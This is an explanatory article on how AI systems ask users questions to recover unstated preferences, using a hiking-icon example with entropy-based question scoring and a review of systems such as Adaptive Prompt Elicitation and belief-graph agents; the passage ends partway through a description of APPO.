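# How AI systems find out what a user wants by asking questions

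## What a request leaves out

A generative model is a computer program that produces new pictures, text or plans in response to a written request, called a prompt. Developers train the program on very large collections of existing pictures and text, and its output follows the patterns in that material. Most prompts are short and leave most of the result unspecified, so some systems ask the user questions, or show options to choose from, before producing anything final. Getting information about what a user wants in this way is called elicitation.

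*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined user, Sarah, who has never learned to write prompts and needs an icon for her hiking club's events. She asks for "an app icon for hiking". Her request gives a subject and a format, but it leaves out whether the icon should show a mountain, a boot, a backpack or a trail. It also leaves out whether the icon should look like a photograph or a flat drawing, what colours it should have, whether it should carry lettering, and how serious it should look. Each of these is a feature, a nameable aspect of an output that can vary. A request is underspecified when several different outputs would satisfy it as worded, and thousands of icons would satisfy this one.

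A longer prompt helps only up to a point. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to Borges's story of cartographers whose perfectly accurate map was as large as the empire. A prompt that settled every object, shadow and texture would approach the size of the picture itself. Leaving things out is therefore normal and sensible, but it becomes a problem when the user leaves out the wrong things.

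An image model that asks no questions has to guess every feature the prompt leaves open. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) treats this guessing as inference from the spread of people's tastes. In its example, a user asks for a robot relaxing under a tree without giving the kind of tree or the colour of the robot, and the model supplies whatever people who write such prompts tend to want. This often helps users, since someone who barely cares about the tree doesn't have to describe it. But it serves people with unusual tastes poorly, and it makes different users' pictures alike in the features nobody mentioned.

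Models fill the gaps in a request partly from their own habits, not just with what most people want. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports a test in which four image models received identical prompts. Other models described the style and background of each picture, and a simple classifier predicted from the description alone which model had made it. With one set of style descriptions, the classifier was right 60 to 66 percent of the time, where chance is 25 percent. If all four models had followed the same public taste, it should have done little better than chance.

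Users are unlikely to notice this. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of how image models fill in neutral prompts, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 matched the prompt in 99.6 percent of its pictures but also scored highest of four models for stereotyped content. A model can therefore follow the prompt almost perfectly and still choose the unspecified details badly. *DefaultShift* (2026) reports that single pictures from an underspecified prompt look plausible, and that a model's tendency to use certain colours appears only across repeated samples. Sarah, who gets one icon, would see no sign that the model had made a choice for her.

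*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models guess requirements that a prompt leaves out. It used 60 requirements that a developer might plausibly have for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice, describing products). Each prompt stated only half of the requirements for its task, and the researchers checked whether the output met the others. In 41.1 percent of cases the models met an unstated requirement almost every time. The figure was 70.7 percent for requirements about format and 22.9 percent for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a warning about the weather. The models are old by now and the stronger ones guessed better, so the overall level has presumably risen. The gap between conventions, such as format, and special cases seems more likely to last, because a convention is by definition something that most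 people want. The guesses also changed between versions of the same model. After an update, GPT-4o was 48 percent less likely to produce text that readers could skim when the prompt had not asked for this.

The guesses are about the user's latent intent, which is what the user wants from an output beyond what the request states. For pictures, Wen and colleagues define it as the value the user wants for each visual feature, such as lighting or style. The definition assumes that the user has already settled on every value and that the system cannot see them. This makes the mathematics easier but oversimplifies what people want. Sarah is undecided on some features because she does not care about them, and on others because she has never thought about them.

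### Three kinds of open detail

Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) separate these cases in *How Systems Treat Intent*, a review of published systems in which a person and an AI make something together, such as a text, a program or a design. They searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery for papers from January 2016 to August 2026 at eleven human-computer interaction venues. They kept 193 of the 1,352 records they found and added 5 papers that the search had missed, for a total of 198. For each system, they recorded, among other things, what its design assumes about details the user has not specified.

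A detail is **underconstrained** when any reasonable choice would satisfy the user. For example, a user of Sonora, one of the reviewed systems, might add a sound to a three-dimensional audio scene by voice without specifying its volume or position. The system should choose such details itself and make them easy to change, as Sonora does with its defaults. Asking about them would take up the user's time without improving the result.

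A detail is **underexpressed** when the user has settled it but not conveyed it. Sarah's club may have used dark green for years, but she did not think to say so. Since an answer already exists, the system should ask for it, or propose a reading and let the user correct it. Sometimes the answer is hard to put into words. Ram and colleagues cite Gensors, a system that watches for conditions its users define. A parent using it may know exactly what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" but be unable to state the criteria, and can supply example pictures instead.

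A detail is **indeterminate** when the user has not decided it but would have a preference if shown options. Sarah may never have considered whether the icon should be playful or sober, but she would reject one of them on sight. Designers who use ImaginationVellum, a canvas for early visual ideas, are undecided in this way about nearly everything, and they arrange sketches and images to discover what they want. The system should show options, although the options it shows help shape the user's preference.

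Ram and colleagues took the idea behind this scheme partly from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who held that a person can commit to a goal without settling every detail of it. They acknowledge that a paper about a system does not reveal what its users had in mind, so they classified the assumptions of designs instead. The 198 papers therefore show how designers treat open details, but not how often real users are indifferent, silent or undecided.

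### "Any style is fine"

Suppose the system asks Sarah about style. She says any style is fine, but rejects the watercolour of a boot that it gives her. If her answer was true, style was underconstrained and a watercolour should have satisfied her.

There are several possible explanations for her rejection. She may dislike the boot and have nothing against watercolour, since a picture shows a value for every feature at once and we can't tell from a rejection which one caused it. In that case style remains underconstrained. She may have meant any style normally seen on a phone and not mentioned that limit because it seemed obvious, in which case style was underexpressed. Or she may really have had no preference until she saw the picture, in which case style was indeterminate when she made the request.

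A second display, showing the same boot in three styles, can test the suspicion about the boot. If Sarah would accept any of them, style was not the problem. Telling an unspoken limit from a newly formed preference is much harder, because it depends on what she would have answered before she saw anything, and the only evidence of that is her memory. Because the definition of "indeterminate" also refers to what a user *would* prefer if shown options, nothing Sarah sincerely says beforehand can rule it out. Indifference and a preference that has yet to form feel the same to her. This is a weakness for sorting details in advance. It matters less in practice, since showing a few styles side by side serves a user with an unspoken limit about as well as an undecided one, provided that the set contains something she can accept.

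Experiments suggest that undecided users are common. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, participants could answer a question directly or ask for examples or a technical explanation. Nobody answered all ten directly. Participants went on to state a preference 85 percent of the time after asking for examples and 75 percent after asking for explanations. Every feature except gender was easy for some participants and not for others, so a designer cannot decide in advance which features to ask about and which to show. But these participants knew they were unsure, and the design let them say so. Someone like Sarah, who thought she had no preference, would be hard to spot in this study.

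Asking users about something they have no preference about can also do harm. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) describes a student looking for housing who mentions only a low rent, though she also wants an unfurnished place within ten minutes of the university. The cheapest option is a furnished room 17 minutes away. When she sees it, she objects to the furniture and later to the distance, and she ends up with an unfurnished studio five minutes from her lectures, which is the best choice for her. If the system had started by asking whether she preferred a room, a studio or an apartment, she might have said "apartment" because apartments are usually unfurnished, even though she doesn't care about the type of housing. That answer would have steered her away from the studio. The example is invented, but it is plausible that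 people answer direct questions even when they have no preference.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared AI agents that had a person's description of their own preferences with agents that had a record of the person's choices. The agents with the choices predicted later decisions better on average, and as few as two choices could be as useful as the description. This suggests giving Sarah's rejection more weight than her statement that "any style is fine", although turning down a single picture is weaker evidence than choosing between two that differ in one known respect. A sensible system would treat her statement as permission to pick a style, and her rejection as a reason to vary one feature at a time.

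### Numbers for an unknown want

A system cannot see Sarah's latent intent, but it can assign a probability to each thing she might want. Suppose that among people who ask for a hiking icon, 1/2 want a mountain, 1/4 a boot, 1/8 a backpack and 1/8 a trail. The system can use these fractions as its starting probabilities for Sarah. If she then says "no mountains", the mountain drops out and the other probabilities double, to 1/2 for the boot and 1/4 each for the backpack and the trail.

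Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the system is about an answer. It is the sum of each possible answer's probability p times the base-2 logarithm of 1/p. For Sarah's original four possibilities, this gives 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits. Someone who asks "A mountain?", then "A boot?", then "A backpack?", and stops as soon as the answer is clear, also needs 1.75 questions on average. Four equally likely possibilities would give 2 bits, and a certain answer gives 0.

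Entropy does not measure how much a detail matters. A choice among eight equally likely greys for the bootlace has 3 bits of entropy, more than the choice of the main element, even though Sarah does not care about the bootlace. Accounting for importance requires a utility, a number for how good an output is for the user. M R and colleagues use as their utility the share of wanted details that the output contains, with each detail weighted by how much it matters. The weights depend on the purpose of the output. In a picture of a family at breakfast, the wood of the table may matter little, unless the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

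An icon's expected utility is its average utility over everything Sarah might want, weighted by probability. Suppose the main element has a weight of 0.75 and the background colour 0.25, and Sarah wants green with probability 0.6. A mountain on green then has an expected utility of 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.525, and a boot on green about 0.34. The mountain is the better guess, but on average it still loses almost half of the possible value. The value of information of a question is how much Sarah's answer would raise the expected utility above 0.525.

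This arithmetic fits underexpressed details best, because a true value exists and the probabilities describe how uncertain the system is about it. An underconstrained detail can have a weight of zero. The arithmetic fits indeterminate details badly, because the user doesn't want a particular value yet. A probability can then only describe what the user would choose if shown certain options, and it may change with the options.

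### Earlier work

Librarians dealt with incomplete requests long before generative models existed. Robert Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) distinguishes four levels of need: a visceral need that the person cannot express, a conscious but ill-defined need, a formalized need that the person can state, and a compromised need, which is the question recast to suit what the library's files can deliver. The librarians Taylor interviewed worked backwards from the compromised question, and one request to verify a place name turned into a search on rat repellents. "My function is to help him decide what it is he wants," one of them said. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems*, by Aliannejadi, Gwizdka and Zamani, argues that traditional search systems supported only the formalized and compromised levels, and that systems built on language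 models could support all four. Research on software assistants introduced probabilities for deciding when to ask. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) sets out twelve principles for programs that share the initiative with their users. Among them, a program should consider its uncertainty about the user's goals and use dialogue to resolve it, after weighing the burden of asking. His example, LookOut, read an incoming email and computed the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked if it was middling, and opened the calendar if it was high. Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) extends this reasoning from one decision to a series. The system has probabilities over the user's possible utility functions, each question carries a penalty, and at every step the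 system either asks again or decides. Earlier methods picked the question that promised the most by itself, and Boutilier pointed out that a system using them stops too soon when no single answer would change its decision but two answers together would.

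## What the user knows and what the system knows

Sarah can tell whether an icon suits her hiking club, but she cannot predict which icon a given prompt will produce. The system knows a great deal about how prompts turn into pictures and almost nothing about Sarah, where "knows" means that it has the information in a form that can affect its output. Wen and colleagues describe these gaps as complementary kinds of ignorance and give a formula that relates them.

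An image model, written π, takes a prompt x and produces a picture y. There is some randomness in this, so each prompt has a range of possible pictures. The user's latent intent is θ\*, and U(y, θ\*) is the utility of picture y for someone with that intent. The best prompt, x\*, is the one with the highest expected utility:

x\* = the x that maximises E[U(y, θ\*)], where y is a picture that π produces from x.

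Finding x\* requires knowing both θ\* and π. A user who writes prompts by hand knows θ\* and tries to learn, by trial and error, how to turn intents into prompts for a model she cannot inspect. A program that rewrites prompts automatically can learn a great deal about π, but it turns one prompt into another without using θ\*.

Park and colleagues add a second difference. In their model, the system knows how preferences are distributed across people, while the user knows only her own. One of their examples is a traveller who asks for an itinerary in an unfamiliar city. The system has information about what the city offers and about patterns in visitors' tastes. Some visitors prefer museums and historical sites, while others prefer restaurants and cafés. The traveller has a sense of her own tastes but doesn't know what is available, so she can't say which kind of visitor she will be. Because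 tastes come in patterns, the system can use her answer about two options to infer her preferences about others. If she prefers a particular museum to a particular café, she will probably like other museums too.

Not knowing other people's tastes also makes it hard for a user to write a good short prompt. Park and colleagues describe an ideal user who mentions exactly the preferences that are worth the time to mention. To do this, Sarah would have to know what the model would make if she left a preference out. If it makes most hiking icons dark green anyway, she doesn't need to ask for that color.

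Both accounts are idealised and probably overstate what the system knows. In Wen and colleagues' design, a language model proposes the features and a separate image model draws the picture, so the part that asks the questions cannot directly observe how the image model interprets words. The system's advantage is that it can run a prompt hundreds of times and count the results, whereas Sarah sees one icon. Park and colleagues assume that the system knows the distribution of tastes exactly, which is doubtful because different image models produce recognisably different pictures. If the system is wrong about public taste, it will also misjudge which details it can safely guess.

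### The gulf of envisioning

The psychologist Donald Norman divided the use of a machine into seven stages, from setting a goal and forming an intention to evaluating the result. Designers of ordinary software could mostly take the intention for granted. Someone who wants bold text finds a button marked "Bold", and the buttons and menus show what the program can do. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, argue that language models make forming the intention the difficult stage. Typing a request is easy, but the user has to work out what to request, and nothing on the screen lists the possibilities. The gulf of envisioning is the distance between a person's first intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with it.

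In their example, a user types "Write a toast for Taylor". She needs a warm five-minute speech for her best friend's retirement party, with a joke and good wishes for the golf course. There are three gaps between her request and what she needs.

The **capability gap** concerns how to frame a task so that the model can carry it out. To do this, the user needs to know something about what the model can do and how the task is done. Someone who easily makes the many choices needed to cut a two-page text to one page may never have put those choices into words. Familiar tasks can be especially hard to describe. A person explaining from memory how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich has to recall each step without the reminders that come from making one.

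The **instruction gap** concerns wording. Two phrasings that a person would treat as equivalent can produce different results from a model, and users learn only from experience how a word like "punchy" affects the output.

The **intentionality gap** concerns what result to aim for. People who write a toast themselves find out what it should be about as they plan, draft and revise. Someone who types only the goal skips these steps, so they have no standard for judging the finished text and will struggle to say whether the model could do better, or how. This differs from the "gulf of evaluation" Norman had described, in which a machine gives unclear feedback about what it has done. The text of Taylor's toast is clear, but the user lacks a standard for judging it. Subramonyam and colleagues cite an early study of artists who drew still lifes. Those who handled and rearranged the objects produced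 work that experts judged more original, and had more professional recognition years later. This fits the theory, although better artists may simply explore more.

In terms of the formula, the instruction gap is ignorance of π. The capability gap is partly ignorance of π and partly difficulty in stating θ\*. The formula doesn't cover the intentionality gap because it assumes a complete θ\*.

The gulf is a theory from 2023, based on research on writing, problem solving and interface design. Models have since become much better at interpreting loosely worded requests, so the instruction gap has presumably narrowed. The intentionality gap depends on the user, so there is no such reason to expect it to narrow. A better model will give her a more polished toast, which she may accept more readily without having thought about what she wanted.

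People who work in the field seem to have these difficulties too. In *The GenUI Study*, Chen, Knearem and Li (2025) gave 37 professionals at a North American technology company a tool that generates screen designs from descriptions. The group consisted of 11 interface designers, 7 user researchers, 7 product managers and 12 software engineers. Each spent a week on a small project in autumn 2024, kept a daily journal and then gave an interview. The researchers write that such tools needed to get better at, among other things, formulating the problem in its context and taking in what users intend. They describe the tool as good for a first draft and weak in the "last mile". The study covers one company and one tool, which is now two years old, but its participants build software for a living, so they had a better chance than Sarah of guessing what information the tool needed.

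### Why neither side can close the gap alone

The argument that the user and the system have to exchange information has four premises:

1. The best prompt depends both on what the user wants and on how the model turns prompts into outputs.
2. The user cannot predict the model's outputs well enough to pick that prompt.
3. The request, together with whatever else the system has about the user, fits several different wants, and the differences matter to her.
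4. Each side can get what it lacks only from the other: the user by seeing what the model produces, the system from the user's answers, choices and corrections.

If all four hold, neither side can reliably reach the best output alone.

The first premise restates the formula. An invented example illustrates the third. Suppose two people each ask for "a city scene", but one means a skyline at night and the other a crowded market street. A system that has only the request must treat them alike. If it draws a skyline with probability s, it satisfies the first person with probability s and the second with probability at most 1 − s. Its average chance of success is therefore at most 1/2, whatever s is. Better drawing or a better grasp of English won't raise this limit, because the request doesn't contain the information that distinguishes the two people.

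A matching case for the second premise involves one person and two models. If the models fill in unstated requirements differently, the prompt that gets her skyline from one may get something else from the other. She cannot tell which prompt to write unless she knows how the model she is using fills them in. That knowledge may also go out of date, because the way models do this can change from one version to the next.

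The third premise is false for some requests. A person who needs any city scene to fill a space on a slide will be happy with either the skyline or the market, so the system can guess the details the request leaves open.

The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute, because information can come from elsewhere. Users can read guides to prompting, and systems can consult records of earlier sessions. But even if the premise is true, it doesn't establish that the system should ask questions. A user who dislikes a picture and rewords her prompt is exchanging information too, since she learns something about the model from each picture and the system gets information about her from each rewording. The argument favours questions only if answering them also takes less effort than trial and error, or gives better results.

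Subramonyam and colleagues support both sides of that claim. People tend to fixate on the first solution they see and make small improvements to it, so they may never consider very different ones, which is a reason not to begin with a finished picture. But they also compare guiding a model turn by turn to a game of twenty questions, which may be an inefficient way to get a long output right. That worry applies to questions from the system as much as to corrections from the user.

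Researchers on image search met a version of the same problem in the 1990s. *Digital Libraries* (Picard, 1995) proposed that a search program should learn from its user what is visually important, and should also learn how text descriptions relate to visual data. The first task is close to learning θ\*. Most programs of the time left users to set the weights of visual features themselves, for example 50 percent for texture and 20 percent for colour. *Modeling user subjectivity in image libraries* (Picard, Minka and Szummer, 1996) objected that most users do not know how to choose such settings.

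In Minka and Picard's *Interactive Learning with a "Society of Models"* (1996), two methods of measuring texture gave different results when used to find the pictures most like a picture of bricks. One returned only bricks, but at different scales and with a different fine texture. Whether that is the better result depends on what the user is looking for, and the names of the methods would not help her choose. Their program, FourEyes, asked users to mark examples of what they did and did not want, and used these to choose its measures. This divides the work sensibly, since people can judge pictures without understanding texture measures.

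### Longer prompts

One objection is that users could write more. This works for underexpressed details that the user can put into words. Sarah could add "dark green, no lettering" in a few seconds, and a question about either detail would only delay her. For some kinds of writing, a long prompt may be better than a conversation. Subramonyam and colleagues point out that people who decide what they want in advance do so without interference from the model. When the subject is personal experience or emotion, repeated exchanges may pull the text away from the writer's own point of view.

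But some wants are hard to put into words, however much the user writes. Ram and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell." Sarah might immediately recognise a friendly-looking mountain but be unable to explain what makes it look friendly. Writing more also doesn't help with indeterminate details, because she doesn't have a preference about them yet.

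She also has to know which details to mention, which again depends on the model. Wen and colleagues cite a study by Jonas Oppenlaender of how people write prompts for image models. He identified six kinds of addition: subject terms, style modifiers, image prompts, quality boosters, repeating terms and magic terms. Subject terms and style modifiers describe the picture, but quality boosters and repeating terms are useful only because of how the model responds to them, so Sarah wouldn't come up with them by thinking about her icon. Newer models probably need fewer of these tricks, so in this respect the objection is stronger than it used to be.

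Writing a detailed prompt also takes effort, because the user has to imagine the result and work through choices she would otherwise make along the way. Subramonyam and colleagues argue that someone who needs only an adequate toast may sensibly skip this, and Park and colleagues make a similar point about users who stop at "good enough". So even users who could write longer prompts may not, and may be right not to. A good question reduces the effort, because the system finds the unspecified detail and the user only has to choose.

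### Automatic rewriting

A second program, called a prompt rewriter, could expand the prompt before it reaches the image model. Developers train rewriters on prompts and pictures that people or other models have rated highly. The rewriter learns which words the image model responds to, and turns "an app icon for hiking" into a full description with a style, a composition and lighting.

These methods close much of the instruction gap, since Sarah no longer needs to know any magic terms. Wen and colleagues credit them with more attractive and more varied pictures, and using them for details the prompt leaves open is unobjectionable.

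However, the rewriter can't distinguish between the two people who want different city scenes, because they typed the same words and it has the same information about both. If it writes a beautiful description of a skyline, the person who wanted a market will get a better picture, but it will still show a skyline.

The same limit applies to Sarah's icon. With the earlier probabilities (1/2 for a mountain, 1/4 for a boot, 1/8 each for a backpack and a trail), a rewriter that always adds a mountain is right for half of the people who make her request, and no other rule based on the request alone does better. If the rewriter instead added each element as often as people want it, the icons would be as varied as people's preferences, but it would give people the element they want only 34 percent of the time (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + 1/64).

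A rewriter can overcome this limit by involving the user. It might show her the expanded prompt and let her edit it, or produce four icons with different main elements and let her pick one. Both methods can work well, but they are forms of elicitation because the missing information still comes from her.

### Memory of past sessions

Memory is a more serious alternative to questions, because it gives the system information about the particular user. Park and colleagues note that chatbot providers have begun to save user data and connect their systems to outside sources, since a single request contains so little information. If one of the two people has chosen skylines in the past and the other has chosen street life, the system can treat their identical requests differently without asking any questions. *Should I State or Should I Show?* found that records of choices had an advantage over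 self-descriptions, which also counts in favour of memory.

How far this goes depends partly on what the system stores. *MemBubble* (2026), a test of how memory affects the variety of a model's replies, includes instructions for extracting memories from conversations. The extracting model should keep stable preferences, background and long-term goals, and leave out passing moods, one-off requests and facts about third parties that reveal nothing about the user. These rules are sensible for a profile of a person but fit Sarah's case badly, because her request for an icon is a one-off task and the club's dark green is a fact about the club. A model that followed the rules strictly could discard both and keep only the fact that Sarah likes hiking.

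Some of what a user wants outlasts a single task. Ram and colleagues take from the philosophy of action the idea that a person holds an intention until she has carried it out or reconsidered it, whereas a personal policy applies to recurring situations indefinitely. The club's colour works like a policy, so a system should not have to ask about it every month. Whether this month's icon should look playful depends on the event. If Sarah chose a sober design for a memorial walk, that choice is poor evidence of what she wants for a children's outing.

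The system therefore has to decide which memories apply. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) contains two contrasting sets of instructions. Under "ordinary" personalisation, the model uses clearly relevant memories and does not force in unrelated ones. Under "aggressive" personalisation, it always looks for a connection to what it has stored about the user, even when the question is general. The aggressive version would suit someone who wants the same thing every time, but for Sarah's outing it would probably bring back the sober design.

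FourEyes gives an early measure of how much work memory can save. The program kept several sets of weights from earlier tasks and used the examples in the current session to choose the best fit. Minka and Picard tested it on 25 outdoor scenes, with a simulated person who marked small patches as grass, sky, water and so on until the program had labelled all 4,546 patches correctly. Using texture and colour, it needed about 1,900 examples the first time and about 1,570 when it repeated the same problem with what it had learned. Memory saved only about a sixth of the person's work, even though the task was an exact repeat. The size of the saving doesn't carry over to a task as different as designing an icon, or to today's systems, which can do far more with what they store. The program's design is more instructive, because the stored weights were useful only once the person's new examples had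 shown which set to apply.

A stored preference also has to affect the output. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tests this by comparing two replies to the same request, one from a system with no information about the user and one from a system with memory. The second reply passes if it seems to take the user's preference into account in a way the first does not. This catches systems that store a preference but don't use it. But a reply can pass by applying a preference the user would have set aside for that request, so passing doesn't show that memory could have replaced asking the user.

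Memory works best for stable details that the user has already settled, and it can remove the need to ask about them. When a stored preference may not apply, the system can ask the user to confirm or correct it. If it asks "Dark green again?", Sarah can confirm with one word or say that the children have already picked orange.

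## Asking about one feature at a time

When the system can't fill in a detail from memory, it has to decide what to ask Sarah and how to ask it. Wen and colleagues built a system that does this, Adaptive Prompt Elicitation, and described it in a paper of the same name. In each round, it asks about one feature and shows a picture for each answer it offers. We can follow Sarah's hiking icon through this process, from her first request to the final prompt.

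### From the request to a list of questions

The system keeps a specification, which is a list of features and the values the user has chosen for them. At the start it contains only what the prompt states. For Sarah, that is two pairs, "subject: hiking" and "format: app icon". Each answer adds a pair, and the system writes the final prompt from the whole list.

A language model reads the specification and proposes other features that would help specify the picture. The useful features depend on the subject, so there is no fixed list. For a portrait, the model might propose facial expression or gaze direction, which wouldn't make sense for a landscape. For Sarah's icon, it might propose the main visual element, the palette and the lettering.

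The system also needs a probability for each answer. It has no statistics about people who want hiking icons, so it uses the language model to estimate the probabilities. The model writes descriptions of what someone who gave this specification might want, each with a value for every open feature. If 8 out of 20 descriptions have a mountain as the main element, the mountain gets a probability of 0.4.

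The language model learned these probabilities from its training text, and Wen and colleagues warn that they may carry that text's demographic, cultural and aesthetic biases. For example, the model would presumably overestimate how likely a hiking club on a flat coast is to want mountains. The method is still more flexible than a survey because it produces probabilities for any request, even one nobody has made before.

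For each open feature, the system drafts a question with a few answers that should cover the main possibilities, plus "Other". It asks only one of these questions, then repeats the process with the longer specification. In their tests, Wen and colleagues allowed up to five candidate questions per round, with at most five answers each.

### The selection rule

Each candidate question gets a score:

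score = α × H

Here H is the entropy of the answer in bits, and α is a weight for how much the feature affects how well the picture matches what the user wants. The system estimates both from the sampled descriptions. Wen and colleagues assume that a clear answer is reliable and therefore reduces the feature's entropy to zero. The score is then the number of bits the answer would remove, multiplied by the feature's importance. Entropy is only a stand-in for the benefit of an answer, but it is easy to compute.

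Suppose the language model has written 20 descriptions of hiking icons. Eight have a mountain as the main element, six a backpack, four a boot and two a trail, so the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is

0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 1.85 bits.

With a weight of 0.9, the question about the main element scores about 1.66. The descriptions divide equally among four palettes (greens, browns, oranges and blues), so the palette question has an entropy of 2 bits and, with a weight of 0.4, scores 0.8. The system therefore asks about the main element first. If it had used entropy alone, it would have started with the palette.

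Sarah picks the mountain, and the specification now has a third pair, "main element: mountain". The language model writes 20 new descriptions, all with mountains. Greens now appear in ten, blues in six, and browns and oranges in two each. The model also proposes a feature that wasn't in the first round, the shape of the mountain. Ten descriptions have a single sharp peak, five a range and five a rounded hill.

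| Round | Feature | Probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main element | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.85 | 0.9 | 1.66 |
| 1 | Palette | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Shape of the mountain | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Palette | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.69 | 0.4 | 0.67 |

The system next asks about the shape of the mountain, a question it would have skipped if Sarah had picked the boot. Her answer also reduced the entropy of the palette from 2 bits to 1.69, even though the system hadn't asked about the palette. Park and colleagues' system also uses links between features, but its links come from real people's tastes, while this system's come only from a language model's descriptions.

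### Showing the answers

The system turns each answer into a picture. It writes a prompt for each answer by combining the specification with that answer's value, then sends the prompts to the image model with the same settings and random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random noise the model starts from. Prompts that differ in one phrase usually give similar compositions if the seed is the same, so Sarah can compare four palettes on roughly the same icon.

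This is the test suggested earlier for the rejected watercolour boot, but it doesn't fully isolate one feature. Replacing a mountain with a boot changes the composition regardless of the seed. The image model also has to fill in every feature that is still undecided, and may do so differently for each answer. If it makes the mountain green and the boot brown, Sarah may pick the mountain because she likes green.

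The pictures appear side by side with labels, and Sarah clicks on one. She only has to recognise what she wants, which is easier than describing it. If none of them fits, she can choose "Other" and type an answer. A panel next to the question shows the specification, and she can add or change entries at any time. One participant in Wen and colleagues' study liked the panel because it showed that the system had understood the request.

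When Sarah presses "Submit", a language model writes guidelines for prompting the particular image model, then follows them to turn the specification into the final prompt. The prompt rewriters described earlier do the same job, but without a user's answers to work from. If she doesn't like the picture, she can go back to answering questions or editing the panel.

One longer session comes from the study in which people rated the results as closer to their intentions than pictures from hand-written prompts. A participant asked in 21 words for a large, light bedroom with a fireplace, a four-poster bed and big windows. In the first answers, the participant chose a modern minimalist style, a wooden floor, murals with nature scenes and a pale stone surround for the fireplace. Later answers covered the wall colours and the paintings, and the last ones covered the blinds, the ceiling and the side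 tables. After six rounds of pictures, the prompt had grown to 160 words. The choices went from broad to fine, as one would expect if the system gives broad choices higher weights.

### Belief graphs

An earlier design, from Google DeepMind, asks its questions in words. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that organises its uncertainty around the objects in the picture.

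Their system uses a language model to turn the prompt into a belief graph. The nodes are entities, mostly objects, that are either in the prompt or likely to appear. For a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph gave a fork a 35 percent chance of appearing. Each entity has attributes, and each attribute has a list of possible values with probabilities, such as a 9 percent chance that the breakfast is American. The edges are relations between entities, such as the fork's position on the table. Every entity, attribute and relation also has an importance score between 0 and 1.

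After each answer, a language model merges the new information into a longer prompt and builds a new graph from that prompt. Wen and colleagues' system instead adds each answer to a list of pairs, so earlier answers can't get lost when a model rereads the prompt.

Users can see and edit the belief graph. It shows them more than Wen and colleagues' panel, which includes only what the user has already settled. In a belief graph, Sarah could see that green was the most likely palette and correct it without waiting for a question. Hahn and colleagues surveyed 143 people who generate images at least once a month. About 88 percent thought a graph of entities could help them, and 91 percent thought clarifying questions could. They were judging a proposed feature, though, and a graph of a complicated scene might be less appealing in daily use.

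Hahn and colleagues tested three ways of choosing questions. Their **heuristic agent** uses a formula much like Wen and colleagues' rule. For an attribute, the score is

importance of the entity × importance of the attribute × probability that the entity appears × entropy of the attribute's values.

In one of their graphs, a dog chases a rabbit. The rabbit's expression is "scared" with probability 0.8 and "determined" or "playful" with probability 0.1 each, which gives an entropy of 0.92 bits. Its colour is much less certain, with brown and white at 0.25 each, grey at 0.2 and black at 0.15. Colour also has the higher importance, 0.9 against 0.5, so the agent would ask about colour first. Because the fork might not appear, a question about its handle gets about a third of the score it would get if the fork were certain to be there.

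Instead of using the formula, the **belief-prompted agent** gives the graph and the conversation to a language model, which chooses and writes the question. The **principle-prompted agent** gives the language model only the conversation and four principles: don't ask for information the user has already given, reduce uncertainty, stay relevant, and make the question easy to answer.

In the main test, each agent asked a simulated user 15 questions. A simulated user is a language model that answers questions as a user with a hidden goal would. Here the goal was a detailed description of a target picture. Hahn and colleagues then scored how well the agent's picture matched that description, from 0 to 1. On 30 artistic and design scenes, pictures made from the original short prompt scored 0.35. The heuristic agent scored 0.69, the belief-prompted agent 0.86 and the principle-prompted agent 0.96.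 The order was the same on two other sets of images.

Asking questions clearly helped, but the heuristic agent, which followed an explicit rule, did worst of the three. This casts some doubt on Wen and colleagues' rule, which has nearly the same form. Bad inputs partly explain the result. The heuristic agent once asked whether there was a cake when the prompt had already mentioned one, an error that can arise if the language model gives the cake a probability below 1. The belief-prompted agent relied heavily on the importance scores, and its questions got worse when those scores were inaccurate.

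The test also favoured long questions, because simulated users don't get tired of answering them. The principle-prompted agent, for example, asked in a single question whether the cake was on a plate or a stand, what colour it was and what shape it was. Human raters who read the conversations complained about long questions from the two better agents and uninformative ones from the heuristic agent. The gap might have been smaller if the test had limited the user's effort instead of the number of questions.

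In Wen and colleagues' own tests, their rule did better on most measures than a language model that chose questions freely. The two results are compatible because the systems differ in much more than the rule. Together they suggest that an explicit rule is worth having only if the probabilities and weights are good. Hahn and colleagues used Gemini 1.5, now several generations old. A current model would presumably build better graphs, but it would also choose better questions without one.

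### Learning from picked pictures

A system can also learn what a user wants without asking questions. *Preference-Guided Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2026) presents APPO, a system that shows nine pictures at a time. The user clicks on the ones closest to what she wants, without giving reasons. APPO then changes the prompts that produced the pictures and shows nine more.

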